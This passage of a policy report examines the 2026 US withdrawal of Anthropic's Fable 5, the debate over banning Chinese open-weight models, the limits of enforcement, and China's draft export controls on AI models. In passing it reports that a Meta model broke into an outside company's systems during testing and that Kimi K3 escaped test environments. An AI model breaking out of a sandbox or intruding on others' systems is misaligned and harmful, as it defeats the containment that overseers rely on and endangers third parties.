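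More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, which had also taken Mythos 5 away from people who defend computer systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened allied countries' cyber defences too.

Many critics objected to the method more than to the idea of stopping a dangerous model. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by outside experts, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. Anthropic's statement repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process written into law by Congress and based on technical facts. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's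 office (2026). They asked whether the department had skipped the notice process that the statute requires, whether open-weight models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans as well, and used export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. That would explain why officials had first asked for a pause, and why one reportedly said the model should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own computer systems.

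The best defence of the order is its speed. Three days after the release, officials believed that hostile states could obtain a hacking tool, and a decision under a law with hearings and deadlines might have taken weeks. Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need the approval from other departments that a licence decision normally requires, and that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread. He also doubted that more regulation would mean more security. His argument justifies a short emergency stop better than it justifies leaving a company to guess what would end one. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, therefore asks for a standard way of assessing risks and for remedies milder than a shutdown.

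### Controlling a service and controlling files

The order worked almost perfectly as a way to withdraw a service, and no official had to read a message, inspect a download or search a computer. Nobody could get around it with a VPN, because no server was responding. This supports the view that a few companies are enough to enforce a control, at least while the weights stay on machines those companies run or rent.

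Enforcing the order required no surveillance because everyone lost access to the models. Keeping lawful users connected would have required checking everyone's identity papers, since a company can't identify foreigners without also checking Americans. Now that the models are back, every request still passes through Anthropic's filters, and the company has promised to tell the government about malicious use. Using a model as a service therefore involves some monitoring.

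The order had no effect on model files people already had. If Anthropic's tests are right, then throughout the 18 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 could do what the government objected to. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, a letter three days later could not have recalled them, just as Meta's notices did not recall LLaMA.

People can also gain unauthorized access to hosted services. Tom's Hardware reports that in April outsiders used information from a data breach to access Mythos, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected partners. Anthropic could at least block such users once it discovered them.

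## The dispute over banning Chinese open-weight models, July to November 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot AI opened access to its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 returned to the market, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, and according to the National Law Review it was the first Chinese model to lead one. The Commerce Department had withdrawn Fable 5 with a letter but could not do the same with K3, so American officials discussed acting against the companies that would host or use it.

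### The options in the White House

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American companies may not export without a licence. The department also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. Security agencies considered a public warning, and the White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all of these efforts. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, and K3 revived the ideas.

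Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Fable by distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the same day. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as also praising "legitimate AI distillation", so he was objecting to covert copying, not open weights. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 for only about 18 days in total before K3 appeared, so any copying must have happened late in K3's development.

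According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the New York Times reported that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks debating options that included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. On 24 July, Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter for Lawfare, wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List.

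### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Startups were among the first to object. On 22 July, 179 of them sent the administration a letter saying that denying them models available abroad would "function as a tax on intelligence". Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides* quotes the letter. Two days later a group led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter defending open weights. It had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and the copy in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 250 names.

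The signatories argued that open weights let a business pick a cheap model for a simple task, keep its data to itself and avoid depending on one supplier. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that only the developer could find in a closed one. They asked for targeted legal measures against unlawful copying.

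Hugging Face, GitHub, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed. To enforce a ban, a government would have to order these companies to delete a model or stop running it. They couldn't lawfully ignore such an order, but many of them earn money from customers who use open models, so they would probably sue and lobby against a ban.

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities, and described two dangers that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce.

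Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military power or repression. Barring American companies from downloading other models would not prevent this, because such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He considers open models potentially riskier in this respect, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But the people he worries about "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

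He proposed three measures instead:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China;
- acting against large-scale distillation;
- requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

He also disputed the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

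Amodei has a commercial interest in the dispute, since Chinese open models compete with Anthropic's. An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies had brought the administration a proposal to ban open-source models. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Amodei denies having sought a ban on open models as a category. That denial doesn't rule out lobbying for measures against particular Chinese companies, and he openly supports some such measures.

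### What Washington did instead

According to the New York Times, the administration dropped the stricter options for the time being after the outcry and turned to making American models more competitive. In early August the White House completed a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that nothing in the unpublished text restricts open models after their release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seemed more afraid of a closed American oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

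In September, Congress similarly advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). By mid-October, the government had still not put any open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile changed its service to make copying harder, for example by stopping users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.

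In November, Trump administration officials discussed making US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes this as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. The officials had not decided whether to make disclosure a formal rule and, according to the report, had so far stopped short of punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

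The toughest proposals came on 20 November from two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, after a seven-month investigation. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that American companies are repeating the mistake they made with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms firm whose cheap equipment Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from buying them. They did not propose stopping private citizens from downloading the models.

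Both chairmen will lose their posts in January because Democrats won the House and the Senate in November. The more urgent fight at the end of the year was over chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scandal over Huang, who resigned and returned within eleven days, led members of both parties to seek stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) describes a House draft that would set federal safety standards for powerful models. Congress had passed neither the chip controls nor the safety standards by the end of November.

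### Which copies each measure would reach

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The ideas officials discussed in 2025 and 2026 would have restricted very different groups of people.

| Measure | Who must obey | What it could remove | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
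| Procurement ban | Federal agencies and contractors | Models in government systems and contract work | All other use |
| Disclosure duty | Companies that use Chinese models | Nothing directly, though some firms might switch | Every copy |
| Liability for hosts and clouds | Hugging Face, Amazon, Microsoft and similar firms | Downloads and ready-made services from American companies | Copies on users' own machines and foreign sites |
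| Entity List | Anyone exporting to the listed company | The developer's supply of American technology | Every published copy |
| Treasury sanctions | Anyone under US jurisdiction | Payments, contracts and paid access | Most copies that people already have |

A procurement ban is the easiest to enforce, because the government owns its computers and can write inspection rights into its contracts. But it still has to know which model each product contains. The committee chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models that went into a piece of software. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they also want a common standard for establishing where a model came from.

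Such lists are reliable only if suppliers know which models their products use and report them truthfully. Anysphere built its coding model, Composer 2, on a version of Moonshot's Kimi and sold it under its own name. According to the National Law Review, Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis of roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, and a small software firm may not know which of its components descend from them.

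The Entity List would do less than its reputation suggests, because it restricts what Americans send to a listed company, while open weights go from the company to Americans. The Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.ai, was already on the list when it published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use it. US government evaluators judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. A listing can make cautious companies avoid a developer, and it makes American chips harder for the developer to buy, but it didn't keep Zhipu's weights out of the United States.

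Treasury sanctions would go further, because they forbid Americans to deal with the sanctioned company at all. They would matter most for large customers. The committee found that new Chinese licences require some big commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, which they could not sign with a sanctioned developer. Someone who downloads free files from an American website pays the developer nothing and signs nothing, so the legal position is much less clear. American sanctions law also exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 that exemption helped TikTok and some of its users persuade judges to block a ban on the app. No court has decided whether the exemption covers model weights, or whether weights are speech.

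In 2024 the Commerce Department used its supply-chain powers to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. The order did not penalise people who kept using the software, but antivirus software is of little use without updates. A similar order against an open-weight model would leave existing copies usable, because a model keeps working as well as it did when it was downloaded.

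### What the DeepSeek bans reached

Governments have already tried narrower bans on a Chinese AI product. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. Australia barred the app from government devices, and the US Department of Homeland Security later excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian systems.

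These measures covered DeepSeek's service, which sends users' questions to China. CyberScoop reports that the House committee on China described the website and app as a direct channel for gathering intelligence on Americans. The measures did not apply to R1's weights, which stayed on Hugging Face. Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 from their own servers within days of its release, and customers who used it there sent no data to DeepSeek.

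The bans were therefore a reasonable answer to the privacy problem, and app stores could enforce them without inspecting anyone's traffic. They are not evidence that the same method would contain the spread of a model. They also named only one company. Reuters reported in September 2026 that a US government website was using a model from Alibaba to help the public search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused its developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

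The European Union can act against the model as well as the app. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and to fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a closed model, this would work much like the American order to Anthropic, but it would rest on a published law. Moonshot could delete K3 from its own pages but could not recall copies that others had downloaded, so the Commission would depend on European hosting companies to stop offering the model and on businesses to avoid using it once it was withdrawn.

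### Whether a ban would bind only the law-abiding

The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, makes the main objection to a US ban. Published weights spread around the world in minutes, he writes, so a ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". K3 is too large to copy in minutes, but his argument still holds if copying takes a few hours. Experts quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times also say that restrictions would not halt China's progress (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). They have an interest in saying so, but Zhipu's record since its listing gives the claim some support.

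MacCarthy agrees that banning open models as a class would be a terrible idea. He wants to ban only models that fail a safety assessment, and he thinks the assessment would be ineffective without the threat of a ban. He points out that Meta began selling a closed model in July and later disclosed that the model had broken into an outside company's systems during testing. He sees no reason to exempt a newer version from the same tests just because Meta intends to publish its weights. Cybersecurity researchers say K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

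He argues against Peng by citing laws on guns, piracy and images of child abuse, which stay in force although some people break them. His point is valid but limited. A ban that reaches 95 percent of users is not pointless just because 5 percent evade it.

However, models differ from guns and abuse images in ways that affect how well a ban works. Seizing a gun leaves one fewer in circulation, but a deleted copy of a model can be replaced from any other copy. Abuse images are the closest parallel, because websites remove known files and possession is a crime. But removing one copy of an image does the victim some good even if others survive, because fewer people will see it, while removing one copy of a model does little good if a would-be attacker can find another.

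A possession offence might still help in a way that MacCarthy doesn't discuss. Hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes, but the police often have to wait for evidence of a plan. If possessing a banned model were illegal, investigators who found one during a lawful search of a suspect's computer could charge him before he used it. This wouldn't require general monitoring, but anyone who had downloaded the model while it was legal could also be prosecuted, unless the law exempted them or gave them time to delete it.

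MacCarthy also claims that people who wanted a banned model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on a large cloud company's servers. That was not true of LLaMA in 2023, which people exchanged by torrent. It is closer to true of K3, because few people own a machine that can run it. But a criminal can rent a suitable server outside the United States, and MacCarthy himself regards offshore facilities as the real enforcement problem. He suggests requiring all developers who want to sell in the American market to comply with its safety rules. A developer that gives its weights away may care less about that market, although Moonshot and Alibaba also sell access to their models.

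Amodei and MacCarthy differ on a ban, but both want mandatory tests for open and closed models. Amodei adds that testing would have to be global and that China would need to agree. Until China agrees, an American agency that found a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model could either stop American companies from offering it, which is MacCarthy's ban, or only publish a warning.

Much of the dispute over enforceability comes from treating several aims as one. The House committee worries that American firms will come to depend on Chinese suppliers and that hidden flaws in the models will put their systems at risk. A ban can address these worries even if only law-abiding firms obey it. A bank that complies no longer depends on Chinese models, even if a hacker in another country still downloads them. Peng's objection is strong only against a ban meant to keep the models from attackers, and Amodei also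 rejects a ban for that purpose.

Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the committee's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy", because any AI system could have flaws that ordinary tests miss. The food-delivery company DoorDash told the investigators that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted and checks the model files against their published hashes. The hash checks would catch a file altered in transit, but not a flaw the developer built in.

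The argument about dependence is better documented. In August 2026, 60 percent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committee thinks this figure may understate Chinese use because it excludes companies that run models on their own machines. But it also excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the true share could be lower.

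Companies choose Chinese open-weight models partly because American models can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text when bought as a service. A ban would make them pay that difference or use a weaker American open model. Uren therefore prefers the committee's recommendation to help American developers build better open models with public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading closed models for training. If that worked, companies would have a reason to switch, and officials would not have to check which models they run.

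### What a delay is worth

The strongest reason to keep a model from attackers is that doing so could give defenders time to repair their systems. That time depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The US government's evaluators put the general lag at six to eight months in mid-2026, though it may be slightly shorter for cyberattacks. The committee reports that in September an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

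This finding came from a competitor, though NIST, the US standards institute, also called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. The committee concludes that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month gap. Five months is not much less than six, but the model's abilities may matter more than the gap. CNAS (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes this point and urges officials to judge Chinese systems by their abilities as well as their distance from the frontier. Most criminals never had access to Mythos Preview, so a free model of similar ability would give them their first chance to use such a tool.

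If defenders with early access to a strong model find and fix 20 percent of the remaining serious flaws each month, the share still open after *m* months is 0.8 to the power *m*.

| Months before attackers get a comparable model | Share of flaws still open |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |

The rate is invented, but the table shows why the earliest months are the most valuable. Anthropic gave defenders time by withholding a model that nobody else could match. An American ban on a Chinese model would begin after publication, and an attacker who already had a copy, or knew where to find one abroad, would be delayed by hours at most. A ban could even hurt defenders. If small security firms relied on the banned model and losing it cut the monthly repair rate from 20 to 15 percent, 44 percent of flaws would remain after five months instead of 33 percent.

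Withholding a model delays some people much more than others. A foreign intelligence service may steal access or build its own model, so it gains little from an open release. A criminal gang that can do neither has to wait for somebody to publish weights. So do hospitals and small companies that were not on Anthropic's list of approved defenders. Developers who withhold a model can reduce the delay for defenders by approving more of them, as long as they can tell defenders from attackers.

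In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. According to public reports that the committee cites, he used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korea had suspended DeepSeek's app the year before, but an app ban does little to prevent this kind of attack. DeepSeek could have cut him off if he used its online service, but if he ran the weights himself, only someone who controlled his machine could have stopped him from using the model.

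CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, which would help defenders without restricting anyone. The assessment could not prevent copying, because a fast connection could download K3 about 20 times in 72 hours. But banks and software makers could learn from it which kinds of attack to expect, and they need to know that with or without a ban.

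### A ban without traffic monitoring

A government could ban a model without inspecting traffic or searching homes by enforcing the ban through companies it can identify. Hugging Face would delete the files, Microsoft and Amazon would stop offering the model as a service, and contractors would certify that they did not use it. These steps would remove the model from most American businesses and keep it from casual users who won't look beyond the first website, perhaps including some less capable criminals.

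The ban would work best on very large models such as K3, because most people lack the hardware to run them and rely on a company that does. People can run a 15-gigabyte model without such a company. They would lose only the usual download page, and one surviving copy abroad could supply them all. Because developers keep getting better results from small models, the ban would become somewhat less effective each year.

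Export controls could still apply before a model's weights exist. Khawam argues that such controls work only at chokepoints, and the computing power needed to train a model is an obvious one. On 19 November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies to a few large buyers of physical goods. It won't remove K3 from circulation, but it may affect how good the next model is.

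A ban enforced by cloud companies would be hardest to apply to customers who rent a bare machine and install their own software. To stop them from loading K3, the cloud company would have to search the files on rented machines for K3's weights, and customers could evade the search by keeping the weights encrypted until they used them. The company could catch more of them by watching what each machine loads into its chips, but it would then be monitoring the work of every hospital, bank and newspaper that rents from it. Without such monitoring, a ban would stop cloud companies from selling K3 to their customers, but customers could still run it on the companies' machines.

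## China's draft export controls on AI models

American officials cannot reach Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, but the Chinese government can stop it from publishing a model. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which would turn that power into a system of export licences. The ministries proposed 40 additions to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission, which dates from 2001. Twenty-three concern AI, and the others concern biomedicine and solar power.

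The draft is milder than the industry had reason to expect. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, a summary of a July *Financial Times* report, describes talks between the commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights. Under the draft, developers who publish their weights would instead get quick approval.

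### Prohibited and restricted technologies

Companies may not export prohibited technologies at all, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts 6 prohibited and 17 restricted entries for AI. One prohibited entry covers AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to escape detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure, military systems or core government systems. Others cover models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, and capable AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own) for sensitive settings such as defence.

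The restricted entries are more varied. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, lists voice identification, tools for finding software flaws, some chip designs, methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, and translation technology for Chinese and the languages of ethnic minorities.

A general-purpose model could need a licence for either of two reasons. One is that its developer trained it on "important data". According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the Chinese internet regulator defines this broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a model does not need a licence on this ground if important data made up no more than 0.1 percent of its training material and the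 developer met other conditions, such as keeping the model from reproducing the data. Officials cannot determine that percentage from the finished weights, so if they doubted a company's word, they would have to examine its training data.

The other reason for controlling a model is that it is very large or very good. According to the Straits Times, this test applies only to models trained on important data, but both law firms treat it as a separate entry, which would extend the controls to many more models.

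### The three thresholds

The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of any model that reaches 10^26 training operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten. Core technology includes the weights, important copies saved during training, the source code, the architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster.

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that the draft's threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in President Biden's 2023 order on AI and his 2025 export rule. No released Chinese model is known to have reached it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

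Developers can stay below 10^26 operations with a very large model if it uses only a few of its weights at a time. A rule of thumb counts six operations for every weight the model uses on each fragment of text: two to produce an answer and four to work out how to correct the weights. A model that used 2.8 trillion weights every time, as many as K3 has in total, would reach the threshold after about 6 trillion fragments:

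10^26 ÷ (6 × 2.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^12.

K3 activates only about 50 billion weights per fragment of text, so a model of its design would need about 330 trillion fragments, 56 times as much text. The estimate leaves out later stages of training, but it supports ChinaTalk's view that total size identifies the strongest Chinese models better than the number of training operations does.

Four released Chinese models have at least 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek and Z.ai have models near or above 1 trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to cross the 2 trillion threshold. Developers can avoid the threshold by choosing a smaller size, however. Moonshot could have made K3 about 30 percent smaller, or trained two models of 1.5 trillion parameters and sent each question to the more suitable one. Alibaba seems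 unlikely to do this, since it announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

A smaller model would still need a licence if it ranked in the top ten. The ministries would look at public evaluations of overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and the number of user requests worldwide. They named no ranking body, and published rankings often disagree, so nobody can say for certain which models qualify. K3 would probably qualify because it led a major coding leaderboard. DeepSeek's models could qualify through heavy use, although none has 2 trillion parameters.

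Akin reads this test as applying at the time of export. A model that no outsider has tried has no ranking, so a developer could avoid the control by publishing the weights on the day it announces the model. Officials could prevent this by evaluating models themselves, but that would take time and the developer's cooperation.

### When sending a file counts as an export

A company that sends a model abroad keeps its own copy, so the commerce ministry had to decide what counts as exporting one. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's answer that restricted technology is exported only if it moves from inside China to somewhere outside. The same model could therefore be treated very differently depending on how foreigners access it.

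| How a restricted model reaches foreigners | Whether it is an export | What the company would need |
|---|---|---|
| They use it through an API, website or app | No | Nothing under these rules |
| A lightweight version runs on their own devices | No | Nothing under these rules |
| The company runs it on its own cloud abroad | Yes | An automatic licence |
| A foreign customer receives the weights | Yes | An ordinary licence |
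| The company publishes the weights for everyone | Yes | An automatic licence |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls | Nothing under these rules |

Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a company that licenses its weights to a customer in Singapore has exported them, even if it still owns every right in the model. A company that moves the weights to its own data centre abroad has also exported them.

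The American order to Anthropic in June treated any foreigner's use of a model as an export. The Chinese approach is much easier to apply, because Moonshot would not need to know its users' nationalities. But it gives up protection against distillation, and that protection was the best argument for the American reading. It also does not cover the lightweight models that ordinary people can run at home, although the ministry has not defined "lightweight".

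An ordinary licence involves two steps, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The company applies to the local commerce bureau before it begins serious negotiations, and officials have 30 business days to decide. After signing a contract, it applies again, and the ministry has another 15 business days. The two reviews can take up to nine weeks, not counting the negotiations. The procedure is also built around a buyer and a contract, which a developer who posts weights on Hugging Face does not have.

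The ministry promises an automatic licence for open-sourcing, which it says would amount to approval on filing. Akin warns that officials have not released all the details. The licence covers only restricted technologies, so a developer whose model fell under the prohibition on malicious code could not get one.

The exemption for technology already in the public domain is broader and covers both prohibited and restricted AI entries. K3's weights would stay outside the controls because anyone can download them. But Moonshot could still need a licence for K3's training code, which is part of the core technology if the company has kept it private. According to ChinaTalk, this gives companies an incentive to rush out large models before the final rules arrive.

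### The registration duty and the wait for final rules

The licences are only a proposal, but one part of Announcement 48 took effect on the day it appeared. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, and exports already under way count too. They must register if they:

- transfer ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
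- license technology in China for use abroad;
- let a foreign party become the owner or controller of the technology;
- do anything else that the ministry later specifies.

etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports that companies must name the recipient, the destination, the use and the expected value. The form also asks about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing and to sharing code within a corporate group.

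A change of owner, which would have to be registered under the draft, has already led to a dispute. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese officials later used their power to review investments to make the companies undo the deal. ChinaTalk expects that a similar deal would need an export licence under the new catalogue, so moving a company's headquarters abroad would not free it from Chinese control.

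The public consultation closed on 15 November 2026, and final rules do not seem to have appeared by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's article, posted on 3 December, still describes a consultation draft. The previous revision took about half a year, from a consultation that began in January 2025 (Mondaq, *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*) to a final version on 15 July (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, 2025). At the same pace, the new catalogue would appear around April 2027.

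### The first effects

Within a week of the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the steps for publishing models and licensing them abroad. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called this approval, but registration is separate from export licensing. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) adds that the account named no model versions, destinations or permits. MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. These registrations are good evidence that the paperwork can be quick, at least for companies whose success the government wanted to publicise.

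Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson wrote in November that Tencent had reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's recent models also had weaker offensive and better defensive cybersecurity skills, and the company released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights.

The draft gives developers a reason to remove hacking skills from their models. Its thresholds for malicious-code technology could be read to cover a general model that is good at writing attacks, and a company can neither license a prohibited technology nor publish it with an automatic licence. The draft may also have led companies to act before October, because the government had been consulting the industry since the first half of the year.

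But the Chinese companies also had other reasons for the changes. Z.ai reviewed its GLM-5.3 model for security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August, two months before the draft. American laboratories had been restricting their best hacking models for months. Moonshot's K3 model had embarrassed the company by escaping from a British government test environment, and in October the security firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models would soon be able to do real harm. Ding and Anderson show that the changes followed the draft, but not that the draft caused them.

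The evidence that the draft led Alibaba to withhold its weights is weaker still. In November the new rules required Alibaba only to register, and the proposed licence for publishing weights would be automatic. DeepSeek and MiniMax kept publishing under the same rules. Alibaba also sells access to its models, so it earns more if customers cannot run the best one themselves. It may still have held back out of caution or on an official's advice, but outsiders cannot tell.

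Removing hacking skills from a model could limit misuse more than a licence would, because the change applies to every copy, including one downloaded through a VPN. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that taking offensive hacking material out of the training data strikes a good balance between cost and effect but cannot remove all the risk. Buyers with enough computing power and suitable examples could train some of the skills back in.

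### What it costs to enforce a rule at the developer

The ministry would have far fewer people to watch than a government that polices downloads. Three companies made all four models with at least 2 trillion parameters, and at most a few dozen firms could plausibly build another soon. All of these firms have offices, bank accounts and executives that the Chinese police can reach. The draft does not require anyone to monitor foreign internet traffic, and it would not apply to users abroad.

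The remaining enforcement work is mostly checking what companies report, because companies decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list. Officials can count a model's parameters from its file, but they would need the developer's records or its data-centre logs to learn how many operations went into training. Such checks appear to have been light under existing controls. A July 2025 Mondaq article by lawyers found that companies rarely applied for licences to export restricted technology, even though the catalogue's entry on recommendation algorithms seemed to cover software that many internet firms use. A system that relies on companies to come forward costs little to run, but that cost is a poor guide to what thorough enforcement would cost.

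Officials could not recall copies that have already spread, just as Meta could not recall LLaMA. The power is therefore useful mainly for controlling future models, and only while the developer still has the sole copy.

Even then, the control applies only to Chinese developers. If Beijing refused to allow a dangerous model to be exported, that would keep it from criminals abroad only until a company elsewhere published one as good. This limit may matter less to the Chinese government than to a regulator worried only about misuse, because the government also wants to keep a lead over foreign competitors. ChinaTalk classes the controls on large models and chip designs as mainly about protecting intellectual property, and those on hacking tools and training data as mainly about state security.

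### A licence from a state that controls information

An opinion piece in the state-run Global Times (2026), by a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls the revision routine trade regulation and export controls a sovereign right. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the revision was "more than routine maintenance", because it covers industries in which China has a growing advantage.

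An export licence gives officials more power over a model than over most goods, because a model answers questions about politics. Chinese companies already need official approval to offer AI services to the public at home, and regulators check whether the answers fit approved views. Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, two months before the draft, that developers build some of this political control into the weights, so it remains when the model goes abroad. The licence would add a second decision, on whether the model may leave the country.

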